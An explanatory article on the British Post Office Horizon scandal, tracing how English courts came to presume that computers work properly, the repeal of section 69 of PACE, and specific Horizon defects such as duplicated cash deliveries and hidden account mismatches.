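# Reliance on unverified computer and AI outputs in legal and official decisions

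## What does it mean to rely on a computer's output without checking it?

Courts and public bodies act every day on computer outputs such as bank balances, fingerprint matches and benefit calculations. An *output* is any figure, record, match, text or decision that a computer system produces and someone acts on. Relying on an output without checking it means treating it as true when nobody has compared it with evidence from outside the system. This usually does no harm, but when the output is wrong and the person acting on it has power over somebody else, the result can be a debt, a dismissal or a prison sentence, as happened repeatedly at the British Post Office.

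The Post Office serves the public through branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters, often shopkeepers, who are responsible for the money. From 2000, branches had to use Horizon, a computer system supplied and run by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon recorded every counter transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold, but it had *defects*, or faults that could make its output wrong. Lawyers in the Horizon cases speak of "bugs, errors and defects", a phrase that the tribunal in *Post Office Limited v The Information Commissioner & Anor* was still using years later.

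Lee Castleton became sub-postmaster of a branch in Bridlington in June 2003. Early in 2004 his weekly accounts began to show a growing *shortfall*, the amount by which the cash and stock in a branch fall below the figure recorded by Horizon, the Post Office's computer system. The shortfall had reached £22,963.34 by 17 March. On 23 March an auditor counted the cash and put it at £25,758.75, and the Post Office suspended him the same day. Castleton argued that no money was missing and that Horizon had created the losses. In *Post Office Ltd v Castleton*, Judge Richard Havery (2007) summarised his case as being that the losses were "illusory not real". Castleton had promptly reported shortfalls in four separate weeks, and the Post Office's barrister disclaimed any allegation of dishonesty. The Post Office still sued him for the money, and he represented himself at trial.

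Fujitsu held a log of every keystroke in the branch and could use it to trace each transaction. The Court of Appeal (2021) noted in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* that the Post Office had a contractual right to see this log. A sub-postmaster could not even register a dispute in Horizon and had to ring a helpline.

### From the counter to the courtroom

There were six steps between a customer being served at Castleton's counter and the judgment against Castleton, and someone could have made a check at each step.

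| Step | At Marine Drive | Who could check, and against what |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A customer paid a bill, drew a pension or bought stamps | Clerk and customer, against the cash and the slip in front of them |
| Data entry | The clerk keyed the transaction into Horizon | Castleton, the same day, against the slips; Post Office processing teams, later, against the same slips |
| Software | Horizon stored the entries and added them up | Fujitsu, against its keystroke log and error records; the Post Office, by asking Fujitsu for them |
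| Figure | Horizon printed a weekly balance with a shortfall | Castleton, for the cash that was there; for the cash that should have been there, only someone able to rebuild the total from the slips or the log |
| Decision | The Post Office suspended and dismissed Castleton, then sued him | Its managers, before they acted; the judge, at the trial |
| Sanction | The court ordered him to pay | A higher court, if he could bring it new evidence |

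Once the day's paper slips matched the computer's list, the sub-postmaster sent them away from the branch in sealed bags, so the Post Office ended up with the paper record too. Online banking left no slips.

Havery did examine the software step, and he used algebra to do it. For week *n*, let R be the receipts, P the payments, A the cash and stock at the end of the week, and S the accumulated shortfall. Horizon's weekly print-outs followed the equation

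Rₙ + Aₙ₋₁ + Sₙ₋₁ = Pₙ + Aₙ + Sₙ

Over the ten weeks in dispute, receipts exceeded payments by £4,124.74 while cash and stock fell by £7,085.35. The total, £11,210.09, is exactly how much the accumulated shortfall had grown. (The Post Office had let Castleton put the rest of the £22,963.34 in a suspense account.) Castleton accepted that the branch's entries were correct and nobody disputed the arithmetic, so the judge found it "inescapable" that Horizon was working properly and that the shortfall was real.

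This reasoning is flawed because the equation always balances. Horizon calculated S as whatever sum made the two sides equal. Suppose the system had stored a single £1,000 receipt twice. R and S would both rise by £1,000, the columns would still agree, and the branch would appear to owe £1,000 that no customer had handed over. Havery had tested whether Horizon's figures agreed with one another. He would have needed the slips or Fujitsu's log to check them against the actual transactions at the counter.

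The audit had a similar gap. The auditor's count was good evidence of the cash in the branch, but the shortfall was the difference between that count and a figure from Horizon. She also looked through paperwork such as deposit and withdrawal receipts, which could confirm some of the transactions behind Horizon's figure.

Judge Havery had better evidence than the algebra. Three people ran the branch after Castleton, and none reported a large unexplained loss. The biggest gap during the first one's month was £101.95. This suggests that the computer system was not at fault, though an intermittent fault would also fit. Castleton had a print-out of inputs in which the branch appeared to have declared a cash total of £0.00 twice in one evening, which he said nobody would have typed. Havery had heard no expert on the print-out and called the entries "exiguous evidence" of a flaw. He also declined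 to hear the facts behind other sub-postmasters' complaints, because that would have meant a trial within a trial.

Castleton's signature also counted against him. He had signed each weekly account as correct, and the law treats such an account as an admission by the person who renders it, so he had to show that the £22,963.34 was wrong. Havery remarked that in the event it did not matter who bore the burden of proof. But an email on the Post Office's side reporting the win, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry as *Judgment* (2025), listed the burden of proof first among the key points. A lawyer's written advice, also released by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), explained that suing a sub-postmaster on his own account is easier than proving that the business has lost anything, which would be expensive and slow. Yet, as the Court of Appeal later explained, a branch could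 not start a new accounting period until the sub-postmaster had declared the last one complete. A signature given under that requirement is poor evidence that the sub-postmaster believed the figure.

The judgment against Castleton was for £25,858.95. Costs raised the debt to £309,807, which bankrupted him. The bankruptcy was annulled in January 2023, according to the summary of *Castleton and Post Office Limited* by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026). He is now suing the Post Office and Fujitsu, alleging that they dishonestly withheld evidence that Horizon was unreliable. The defendants argue that a 2019 settlement is a complete defence. *Castleton v Post Office* (*Solicitors Journal*, 2026) reported in May that the Court of Appeal had set aside the plan for a preliminary trial of that question.

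Guildhall Chambers (2024), in *The Post Office*, gives an estimate that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, finding that a fair trial had been impossible and that the prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience.

### Reliable, accurate, unaltered

Havery moved from "the system was working properly" to "the shortfall is real" in a single sentence. Those are separate claims, and a third often accompanies them, that the record is intact. A system is reliable if its outputs are nearly always right under the conditions in which people use it. A particular output is accurate if it matches the facts. A record has integrity if nobody has altered it and nothing is missing from it.

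Any of these can hold while another fails:

- A reliable system can give an inaccurate output. Software with a long good record can still run into a hidden bug for the first time, as the computer scientists and lawyers behind *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing note on the blog Bentham's Gaze, point out.
- An unaltered record can hold a false figure. On 15 January 2004 Horizon recorded £2,654.60 in 20p coins at Marine Drive, over 13,000 of them, where a handwritten count had £254.60. Havery thought somebody might have mistyped it. Horizon kept the mistake faithfully.
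- An unreliable system can give accurate outputs. Dorothy Day, who later ran the same branch, found that bank cards intermittently failed to register, but gave no evidence of discrepancies in her accounts.
- A true document can sit in a record that has lost its integrity. A software bug at the courts service for England and Wales left evidence lost, overwritten or apparently lost, according to *Solicitors Journal*, in *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, whatever the truth of the evidence itself.

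An *integrity guarantee* is evidence, which an outsider can check, of how a system produced an output and that nobody has altered it since. Horizon would have needed one because Fujitsu could change a branch's data without the sub-postmaster knowing. This came out only in the High Court litigation that ended in 2019. An integrity guarantee would not have revealed the problem with the coins, however.

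### Four conditions that people run together

In the Post Office cases, the output was wrong, the people affected could not check it, the system's owner knew of defects, and the owner gave assurances when it had a duty to repair the system or disclose the defects. Each of these four conditions can occur without the others, and each calls for a different remedy.

A wrong output may do no damage. The coin figure was wrong, but it could be checked against the handwritten count and was never used in the weekly accounts.

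An output can also be correct when the person relying on it has no way to check it. Castleton had no access to Fujitsu's log, whether or not the Marine Drive branch's accounts balanced that week. Because nothing went wrong in the weeks when they balanced, nobody noticed that he couldn't check them.

According to the Bentham's Gaze note, all computer systems contain bugs and any well-managed one comes with a list of them, so it is normal for a system's owner to know about defects. Anne Chambers, the Fujitsu specialist who gave evidence against Castleton, readily agreed in cross-examination that a Horizon error had caused trouble at another branch, Callender Square in Falkirk. That error did not by itself make the Bridlington figures wrong. Once an owner knows of a defect, it has a duty of *repair*, which means removing the defect, correcting the outputs it has already falsified, and telling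 the people whom those outputs may have harmed.

An *assurance* is a statement, report or certificate that a system can be relied on. *Verification* is a check of a particular output, or of the process that made it, against evidence independent of the system's owner. Mr Justice Fraser, who tried the sub-postmasters' group claim against the Post Office, encountered a case in which an assurance had taken the place of verification. In a passage that appears in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*, he considered the treatment of Mrs Stubbs, whose MP had been promised "a full investigation". On the material before him, the investigation had consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". Even if her figures had been right and Fujitsu had known of no faults, she would still not have received the investigation she was owed.

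Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Inquiry, was satisfied that Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, as *Neighbourhood Retailer* reported in *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*. He made this finding in the first volume of his report, the only one the Inquiry has published.

People disagree about which condition caused the harm. The Ministry of Justice, in its press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, blames "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", and warns that no change to the rules on computer evidence would stop a party from misleading a court. Bentham's Gaze emphasises the accused's inability to challenge the evidence. Castleton's trial partly supports this view. The judge heard from Fujitsu's own witness about a Horizon fault at another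 branch, but it made no difference because Castleton had nothing to show that the same had happened at his. Fuller disclosure might have given him something, so the Ministry is partly right, but he would also have needed someone able to interpret it.

### Why courts rely on computers at all

Courts should not distrust every computer record. The Ministry of Justice (2025), in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, notes that computer evidence is used in prosecutions for fraud, rape and serious sexual offences, and in very large numbers of prosecutions for driving offences. A fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents. Most such records are right, and many have a built-in check. For example, the sender and recipient of a text message both have a copy, and a customer soon notices a payment that never arrived. Requiring prosecutors to prove that every device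 behind every document worked properly would slow trials for little gain.

Harold Thimbleby, an emeritus professor of computer science writing for the Bar Council, thinks that the successes of computing have made people too trusting. He points out that manufacturers promise very little, citing CrowdStrike, which sold the software that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 "as-is" and without warranty. Such disclaimers are legal precautions and include no failure rate, so they do not show that most outputs are wrong, but they are in tension with assurances in court that a system is robust.

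English law deals with the volume through a *rebuttable presumption* that computers were working properly. A court takes a presumption as true without proof, to save time on the obvious, but drops a rebuttable one once the other side produces enough evidence against it. The Ministry puts this one plainly as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show it is not. The objector must first bring some evidence of a problem, a duty that *The harm that judges do* (2020), an article on Castleton's case, calls an evidential burden. Once there is evidence that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it has to prove that it worked.

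This burden sounds light, but Seema Misra could not meet it. At her trial for theft, the prosecution stressed her failure to identify any particular fault in her Horizon terminal. The barrister Paul Marshall wrote in *Naivety of computer evidence leaves door ajar for more miscarriages of justice* that she could only point out that her accounts did not balance, and the jury convicted her.

The law addresses that difficulty through *disclosure*, the duty of a party, above all a prosecutor, to hand over material that may help the other side. Fujitsu kept a file on each problem that the helpline passed to its specialists, and a Known Error Log of the faults these files revealed. The Court of Appeal knew of no case, among the 42 prosecutions before it, in which the Post Office had disclosed any of these documents. Disclosing the files would not have settled every case. The working paper *Prosecutions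 and Appeals* (2021) cites evidence that Fujitsu sometimes attributed unexplained problems to user error, so a defendant who obtained the file might have found the problem recorded as the sub-postmaster's mistake.

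## Why do English courts presume that a computer was working?

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working because in 1999 Parliament repealed a statute that had made prosecutors prove it. An older rule from the common law, which judges develop case by case, then applied again. Under that rule, courts presume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is evidence to the contrary. A contributor to Law Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, traces the wording to the textbook *Phipson on Evidence*, which the judges in *Castle v Cross* approved in 1984.

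The rule suited devices that recorded something without human help. In 1968 a judge had to decide whether to admit a film of radar traces from the Thames estuary, where two ships had collided. The objection was that the film was *hearsay*, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. *Analysis of The Police and Criminal Evidence Act, s.69* (Hoey, 1996) recounts that the judge disagreed and treated the film as equivalent to direct testimony. A machine had made the record, and no person had asserted anything. But a print-out of figures that a clerk typed in can be hearsay, because a person supplied the content.

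### Section 69 and the store detective

Parliament was warier of computers. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a statement in a computer-produced document out of evidence unless the party relying on it showed two things:

- there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate; and
- the computer was operating properly at all material times, or any fault did not affect the document or the accuracy of its contents.

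A prosecutor had to prove these conditions were met to the criminal standard. The evidence could come from a witness or from a certificate signed by someone in a responsible position in relation to the computer, who only had to state things to the best of their knowledge and belief. The Civil Evidence Act 1968 set similar conditions for civil courts. According to *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* (Marshall, 2020), Parliament repealed those in 1995, so the Post Office did not have to meet them when it sued Lee Castleton.

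The leading case on section 69 began in March 1989, when police found £78.36 worth of Marks & Spencer goods in a woman's car. She had no receipt. A store detective went through the day's till rolls, which a central computer had stamped with the date and time, and found no product codes for the clothes and no item at £12.57, the price of a joint of beef in the car. The defence argued that the rolls were inadmissible because the detective had no responsibility for the computer.

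The House of Lords rejected that argument in *Regina -v- Shephard* (1992). Lord Griffiths read the section strictly, holding that it applied to every document a computer produced and that a prosecutor could not satisfy it by relying on the old presumption. But he was much less strict about the evidence required. He thought it would "very rarely be necessary to call an expert", and that it would usually be enough to call a witness who knew what the computer was supposed to do and could say that it was doing it. The store detective qualified because she said there had been no trouble with the computer and had seen no sign of malfunction in the rolls.

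That evidence showed that nothing looked wrong, but it could not rule out an error that left the rolls looking normal. Turner (1993), a forensic computer examiner, wrote to the press that the law would now follow the principle "it's been printed by a computer, so it must be true". Other judges were just as easily satisfied. In 1989 one said that if a long print-out contained no internal sign of malfunction, a court might infer that the computer had worked. Judge Havery later reasoned in much the same way about Castleton's balances. In 1994 a court accepted a police officer's word that his speed-measuring device was working.

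### Why prosecutors found it burdensome

Prosecutions did sometimes fail because of section 69. In *R v Cochrane*, which Hoey also describes, the case depended on withdrawals from a cash machine. A mainframe computer had checked the customer's PIN, but the prosecution called no witness to explain how the mainframe worked. The appeal court overturned the conviction.

Critics of the section preferred to cite a case about a breath-testing machine with a slow clock. In July 1992 the clock on the machine at Widnes police station was an hour and thirteen minutes slow, with an hour of the error due to its being kept on Greenwich time in summer. The machine measured a driver's breath at 78 microgrammes of alcohol, against a limit of 35. A sergeant had tested the machine before and after, and a director of the supplier explained that the clock ran on separate circuitry. The Divisional Court still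 quashed the conviction because the prosecution could not show that the computer was operating properly. Hoey, writing while that decision stood, called the outcome "quite absurd".

The House of Lords reversed the decision that February, in *DPP v McKeown* (1997). According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1997), a faulty clock did not matter as long as the prosecution had positive evidence that the computer had handled the information in the statement correctly, from input to print-out. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (Elkington, 2024) quotes Lord Hoffmann as adding that section 69 did not require the prosecution to show that the statement was "likely to be true". The jury or magistrates had to judge that for themselves.

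By then section 69 was a modest safeguard, and its worst absurdity had gone. But its repeal was already well advanced.

### The Post Office's letters and the Law Commission's report

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had consulted on the subject two years earlier in *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1995). The options were to leave section 69 unchanged or to repeal it so that the common law presumption would apply.

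The Post Office (1995) wrote twice in favour of repealing section 69. In July, it described the section as "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and asked for a presumption that the machine was in working order, which the defence should be able to dispute. In October, it explained that many sub-postmasters now did their accounts on a computer that often nobody else used. When the Post Office prosecuted one of them, the defendant was frequently the only person who could give the evidence that section 69 required.

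This was a real difficulty in 1995, but Horizon largely removed it. Once Fujitsu ran a single system for every branch, its staff could testify about the computer, as Anne Chambers did against Castleton. The Post Office still kept the relief it had asked for before Horizon.

Other replies also supported the reforms. The Crown Prosecution Service (1995) called them "much needed", and the Inland Revenue, British Telecom and the Department of Trade and Industry all wanted section 69 repealed without a replacement. Hoey agreed with them on principle. She knew of no research showing that computer records were less accurate than paper ones, and noted that Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and the United States managed without a special rule.

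The Commission's final report, published in June 1997, recommended repealing section 69 and gave five reasons. *The Law Commission and section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, a long critique by the IT consultant James Christie (2023), lists them. One was the Divisional Court's decision about the slow clock, which the House of Lords had already overturned. Another was the anomaly that an expert could base an opinion on a computer print-out that did not satisfy section 69, although the print-out itself was inadmissible. That was a fair complaint, but requiring a check in both cases would also have removed the anomaly, and Christie is surprised that the Commission did not explain its choice.

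The Commission also argued that advances in technology were making section 69 harder to satisfy. This is an odd reason for a presumption, because if it is hard to show that a system is working, it is also risky to assume that it is. A fourth reason was that someone who merely receives a computer document may know nothing about the machine that produced it. That is true of a shopkeeper with a bank statement, but it was not true of the Post Office, which relied on its own system's figures and had a contractual right to Fujitsu's log. The remaining reason was that section 69 failed to address the main causes of computer error.

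A Home Office minister told Parliament that the report was "thorough and comprehensive" (Hansard, 1998). Section 60 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 then provided that section 69 "shall cease to have effect". The presumption replaced it in 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches.

### How the presumption works in a trial

Suppose that a prosecutor alleges theft from a Post Office branch and relies on a Horizon print-out showing a shortfall of £20,000.

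1. The prosecutor produces the print-out. Nobody has to testify that Horizon was working.
2. The defendant has to raise some evidence that it may not have been. She need not prove a fault, only make it a real issue. Her evidence could be her own testimony, an answer that her barrister obtains from a prosecution witness, or an expert's report.
3. If she raises enough, the presumption falls away. The prosecutor must then prove that the computer was working, and to the criminal standard, as Mason, a retired barrister who co-edits a textbook on electronic evidence, explains.
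4. If she does not, the court proceeds on the footing that Horizon worked. The jury may still acquit her, because a shortfall is not itself a theft, but she has lost her best answer to the claim that money is missing.

Under section 69, the prosecutor would have needed a witness or a certificate before the jury could see the print-out, even if the defendant had said nothing about the computer.

Presumptions are common in law. The legal commentator David Allen Green gives the examples of courts presuming that a contract is genuine and that a defendant is sane. He thinks a presumption starts to cause injustice when it is unrealistic or when nobody could realistically rebut it.

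The Law Commission asked in its report how the defence could be expected to produce evidence "without any knowledge of the working of the machine". It answered that courts would ask for no more evidence than a defendant could be expected to produce, and that it "could therefore take very little" to rebut the presumption. The Commission was satisfied that nobody would be convicted merely because they were unable to produce evidence of a malfunction. Most respondents to its consultation agreed that this would work fairly.

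Section 60 included none of that. It abolished the old rule without specifying how little evidence would be enough to displace the presumption, so the safeguard depended on each trial judge applying the presumption as the Commission had expected. Under the Commission's standard, Seema Misra's unexplained losses and her lack of access to Fujitsu's records might well have been enough to require the prosecution to prove that the computer was working. At her trial, the prosecution instead used her inability to identify a fault against her.

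### The circle between rebuttal and disclosure

A defendant who wants to rebut the presumption needs evidence of a defect. The best evidence is usually in the computer owner's error logs, audit reports and records of software changes, so she asks for disclosure. But the courts do not allow what Elkington calls "fishing expeditions", which are requests for a mass of documents in the hope of finding something useful. The defendant has to say what she wants and why it matters, and to do that she needs to know something about the defect she was hoping to learn about from the documents.

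The note on Bentham's Gaze describes the same problem from an engineer's perspective. Someone outside the organisation is unlikely to know which records would reveal an error, or in what circumstances the system has failed before. Even after a known failure, it may be impossible to tell whether a bug or a user's mistake caused it. A sub-postmaster who saw only a wrong total would not have known whether to ask about the network, the stock module or Fujitsu's access to her branch's data.

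Section 78 of the 1984 Act also lets a judge exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair. But a defendant who asks for this has to show why the evidence is suspect, and so faces the same problem.

The prosecutor's legal duty of disclosure applies even when the defendant does not know what to ask for. Elkington relies on this when she argues that the Post Office cases were above all a failure of disclosure. But the duty works only if the prosecutor looks for material to disclose, and a prosecutor who starts by assuming that the computer was right has less reason to look. If the records belong to an outside company, the prosecutor may not hold the error logs.

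The sub-postmasters' civil group claim in the High Court eventually forced the disclosure of documents that had not come out in their criminal trials. The Court of Appeal relied heavily on that material when it quashed convictions in 2021. Few defendants can bring a claim on that scale, and by then the sub-postmasters who had gone to prison had already served their sentences.

Some American judges had dealt with the problem earlier by requiring disclosure from the start. In 1970 a federal appeals court found it "quite incomprehensible" that a prosecutor should call a witness to state a computer's results without making the program available to the defence. The court wanted the program disclosed a reasonable time before trial. Some later American decisions have treated the ruling less favourably. Colin Tapper, an Oxford law professor, quoted the passage with approval in a 1991 article. The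 Law Commission relied on that article, but for a different point.

### Are most computer errors obvious, or the operator's fault?

The Commission took its account of computer error from a single sentence in that article, in which Tapper wrote that computer errors are mostly either "immediately detectable" or the result of mistakes in the input data. In its 1995 consultation paper, the Commission concluded that section 69 missed the main problem, bad data, and that the faults it did cover would usually be apparent anyway.

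Christie checked the article and found that Tapper had been arguing for more caution. The sentence the Commission used to support looser rules in criminal cases comes from his complaint that the civil statute was "quite extraordinarily lax", because it admitted computer records without requiring that whoever supplied the information had personal knowledge of it.

Tapper's sentence could still be true. Programmers find many errors before release, and users soon notice many of the rest. But as Christie points out, errors noticed at once seldom end in a prosecution. Those that reach a courtroom have mostly gone unnoticed, so a judge can infer little about a disputed figure from the share of all errors that are obvious. He cites a Horizon bug that no user could have seen, because branch accounts appeared to balance while the central system recorded a discrepancy against them.

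Lord Hoffmann made a similar assumption in the slow-clock case, where he called it notorious that "one needs no expertise in electronics" to know whether a computer is working. The assumption is more plausible for a breath-testing machine than for an accounting system. The sergeant at Widnes could test the machine with air containing a known amount of alcohol, but a sub-postmaster had no known correct answer to check Horizon's output against.

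Mason objects that the Commission treated computers as "mechanical instruments" and so failed to separate hardware from software. He argues that nearly all serious failures are in the software, and that a machine in perfect physical order can still follow a wrong instruction. In *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (2020), Ladkin, Littlewood and two colleagues, all computer scientists or engineers, conclude that neither the presumption nor section 69's test of "operating properly" reflects how software behaves. Both rules treat the question as having a yes or no answer, whereas engineers estimate how likely a system is to fail over a given period. This criticism therefore counts against bringing section 69 back as it was, as well as against the presumption that replaced it.

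The Commission's other claim, that bad data causes most of the remaining errors, may also be right, but the number of errors of each kind does not measure the harm they do. Section 69 did little about bad data, as *McKeown* confirmed. That was a reason to add a check on the data, but the Commission proposed to remove the check on the machine. In a Post Office prosecution, the operator was also the accused, so anyone who assumed that mistakes usually come from the person at the keyboard would suspect the sub-postmaster first. Christie adds that a badly designed screen can lead a careful user into a mistake, which makes the operator's error partly the system's.

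Hoey's point about the lack of research is still the best argument for the Commission's position. It is a good reason not to treat computer records as more suspect than paper, but a weaker reason to presume that the computer worked, since nobody had produced research showing that either.

### Business records and machine statements

Parliament legislated on the subject again in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Two sections of the Act now govern how most computer records are admitted as evidence in criminal trials, and current reform proposals depend on them.

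Section 117 lets a court accept a statement in a business record as evidence without hearing from the person who made it, if three conditions hold. Somebody must have created or received the document in the course of a trade, business, profession or other occupation, or as the holder of an office. The person who supplied the information must have had personal knowledge of it, or may reasonably be supposed to have had it. Anybody who passed the information along must also have received it in the course of such work. If the document was prepared for a criminal investigation or trial, the supplier of the information must usually also be unavailable, for example through death or illness, or unlikely to remember the matter. The judge may refuse a document whose reliability looks doubtful because of its contents, its source, or the way the information was supplied or the document created.

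Section 117 fits a single sale at a Post Office counter well, because the clerk who keyed it in saw it happen, but it does not fit a weekly shortfall, because Horizon calculated the figure and no person had knowledge of it to pass on.

Section 129 applies when a machine produces a representation of fact whose accuracy depends on information that a person supplied. The output is inadmissible unless the party relying on it proves that the information was accurate. A second subsection preserves the presumption that a mechanical device "has been properly set or calibrated".

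Section 129 therefore guards against bad data, which the Commission thought was the most common error. To rely on a shortfall shown by Horizon, a prosecutor has to prove that the branch's entries were right. But that would not reveal whether Horizon had stored a receipt twice. Neither section requires evidence that the software processed the entries correctly. A judge may reject a business record that looks unreliable, but the defendant first has to give a reason for doubting it, and that reason may be in the system owner's error log.

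## What was wrong with the Post Office's Horizon system?

Horizon sometimes recorded money arriving in a branch when none had, or failed to keep a record of money that had gone out. The accounts could still balance afterwards, and the sub-postmaster saw only a shortfall.

Horizon began in 1996, when ICL Pathway, part of a computer company that Fujitsu controlled, won a contract to let benefit claimants collect their money with a card. Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)* (2019), written for the sub-postmasters' group claim, describes how that scheme collapsed in 1999 and the Post Office took over the project to automate its counters. Fraser, the judge, did not think this history showed that Horizon worked badly. The system handled about six million transactions a day, but the arithmetic was little more than adding and subtracting. The first version, Legacy Horizon, ran until 2010,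 when Horizon Online replaced it.

### How Horizon kept a branch's accounts

When a customer paid £8.40 for a book of stamps, Horizon added £8.40 to the branch's cash and subtracted £8.40 from its stock. The two entries sum to zero, as double-entry bookkeeping requires, and Horizon was designed to reject any customer's basket whose entries did not. It was also meant to store a basket completely or not at all, so that a power cut could not leave half a sale in the accounts.

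The one exception was a transaction that an outside organisation, such as a bank, had already acted on when the system failed. Nobody could simply cancel it, and the clerk had to follow recovery steps on the screen. Some of the sub-postmasters whose evidence the judge accepted had had problems during outages.

In Legacy Horizon, a program called Riposte copied each entry from the counter to data centres in Bootle and Wigan. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness, wrote that Riposte guaranteed the copy would be available there, but Fraser thought "guaranteed" was too strong. The central computers then compared the branch's transactions with those that banks and other clients had authorised or expected. If the two sets differed, the Post Office could send the branch a *transaction correction*, which adjusted its accounts.

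Worden explained that double entry is useful because anyone can check at a desk whether the columns agree, which is quicker than counting cash and stock. A bookkeeper who makes a slip usually gets one column wrong, so the totals no longer match. But software can repeat or lose a whole transaction, including both of its entries, and the totals will still match.

The sub-postmaster compared the books with the cash at the end of the accounting period. Branches closed their accounts weekly until 2005, and after that every four or five weeks, in what the Post Office called a trading period. The procedure went roughly like this:

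1. The sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock and typed in the totals.
2. Horizon compared them with its own figures and displayed any difference.
3. If there was a shortfall, the sub-postmaster paid it in or accepted it as a debt to the Post Office.
4. The sub-postmaster confirmed the accounts, and Horizon opened the next period.

For cash, Horizon's side of the comparison was

expected cash = opening cash + receipts − payments

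and the shortfall was the expected cash minus the cash counted. Anything that made the expected figure too high therefore created a loss on paper. If a pensioner took away £100 and Horizon failed to record the payment, it would expect £100 more than was in the drawer. Errors in the other direction produced surpluses, which were just as false.

### Dalmellington: £8,000 recorded four times

In October 2015 the sub-postmaster at Dalmellington, in Ayrshire, was moving £8,000 in cash to an outreach branch, a part-time counter run from the main branch. Staff recorded a delivery by scanning the barcode on the cash pouch and pressing Enter. This time the screen did not clear, as if the key had not worked, so the sub-postmaster pressed it again. Horizon recorded a new delivery with each press and did not warn that it had already accepted the pouch.

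| Times recorded | Cash Horizon expected from the pouch | Cash actually in the pouch | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8,000 | £8,000 | £0 |
| 2 | £16,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| 3 | £24,000 | £8,000 | £16,000 |
| 4 | £32,000 | £8,000 | £24,000 |

Each of the four entries was a proper double entry, so the books balanced at every line of the table. An auditor who counted the cash that evening would have found £24,000 missing, and Horizon's transaction list would have shown that the sub-postmaster had accepted four deliveries.

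Someone who could see both ends of the transfer could easily spot the mistake, because one pouch cannot arrive four times. Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 duplicated deliveries at 88 branches, going back to 2010. In 108 cases the Post Office had sent a transaction correction or the sub-postmaster had reversed the duplicate, but four were still unresolved. Fujitsu corrected the software in January 2016.

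Most of the branches got their money back on paper, which supports the Post Office's argument that its central checks caught errors. But people dealt with the same fault about a hundred times in five years before anyone removed it. Until each correction came through, the sub-postmaster was liable for the branch's shortfall.

### Callendar Square and the receipts and payments mismatch

The Callendar Square defect, named after a branch in Falkirk, came from Riposte. One counter in a branch could stop receiving the entries made at another. If a clerk moved cash between two tills, one counter might still show the transfer as waiting after somebody had accepted it at another. If a clerk relied on the screen and accepted the transfer again, the branch's expected cash rose by an amount it did not have.

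In 2005, a defect in Horizon made the Falkirk branch's accounts show a false loss of several thousand pounds. Fujitsu later identified 30 affected branches, 20 of which had a mismatch in their accounts. The defect dated from 2000, and Fujitsu released a fix in March 2006. Shortly before the release, Anne Chambers, the Fujitsu specialist who testified against Lee Castleton, wrote to colleagues that the problem had been around for years and affected some branches most weeks.

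So the defect was in the system early in 2004, when Castleton's shortfall was growing. Any branch with more than one counter might have had the Falkirk fault, although at his trial it seemed unrelated to his branch.

The receipts and payments mismatch bug hid discrepancies from branches. It occurred in Horizon Online, and Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) dates most of the incidents from August to October 2010. When a branch closed its accounts with a surplus or a shortfall, Horizon displayed an option to move the difference into a holding account. If the user cancelled and then continued closing the accounts, the difference disappeared from the branch's screen but remained in the Post Office's central accounts.

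A sub-postmaster in this position would have seen a branch that balanced and had no reason to ring the helpline. Fujitsu found the problem through its own monitoring. It affected 62 branches, and Second Sight, the accountants the Post Office later hired to investigate Horizon, put the total at about £9,000, with £777 as the largest single shortfall. These sums are small compared with Castleton's, but the defect's effect on the evidence matters more. It left the branch and the Post Office with different figures for the same account, and neither could tell from its own figures which was right.

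Worden had argued that software errors would tend to affect so many branches, so often, that the Post Office would soon notice them and make Fujitsu act. Staff were studying hundreds of different reports, so there were, in his words, "many pairs of eyes" on the system. Fraser rejected this as supposition and noted that the Callendar Square bug had been in the system for five years. A fault can stay rare for years and still ruin the people it affects, and Fujitsu's own records showed faults that occurred only under an unusual combination of events, such as a clerk working at a certain speed or an outage at a precise moment.

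### Fujitsu's fault records

Each of Fujitsu's fault tickets, known as PEAKs, tracked one reported problem from the first call to its closure. Each entry in the Known Error Log covered a type of problem and described its symptoms, its cause if known, and what support staff should do when it recurred. A defendant could use a ticket to learn what had happened at one branch, and could have used the log to find out whether other branches had reported the same problem.

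One ticket from the early days of Horizon Online describes a crash on 2 March 2010, while a sub-postmaster was transferring £4,000 from one till's stock to the branch's main stock. The problem reached Fujitsu's specialists on 4 March, and they found that the transfer had gone through twice on one side of the accounts. A Fujitsu witness later considered whether a similar fault might lie in Oracle, the widely used database underneath Horizon, and said that such a bug "would be huge". Worden thought that possibility too remote to consider. The judge did not decide which supplier's program was at fault in any given case, because a sub-postmaster's account was equally wrong whoever had written the code.

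These records covered only problems that somebody had noticed and reported, but they showed far more than a branch could see for itself. During the group litigation, the Post Office resisted handing over the Known Error Log, which its lawyers called a red herring, but the log became some of the most important evidence in the case.

### Changing branch data from outside

Fujitsu's staff corrected the £4,000 transfer by inserting a balancing entry into the branch's accounts from outside the branch. Fujitsu said this was the only time anyone had used Horizon Online's tool for inserting such entries. But some support staff also had wider permissions, which let them alter or delete data in the central database that held the branches' accounts.

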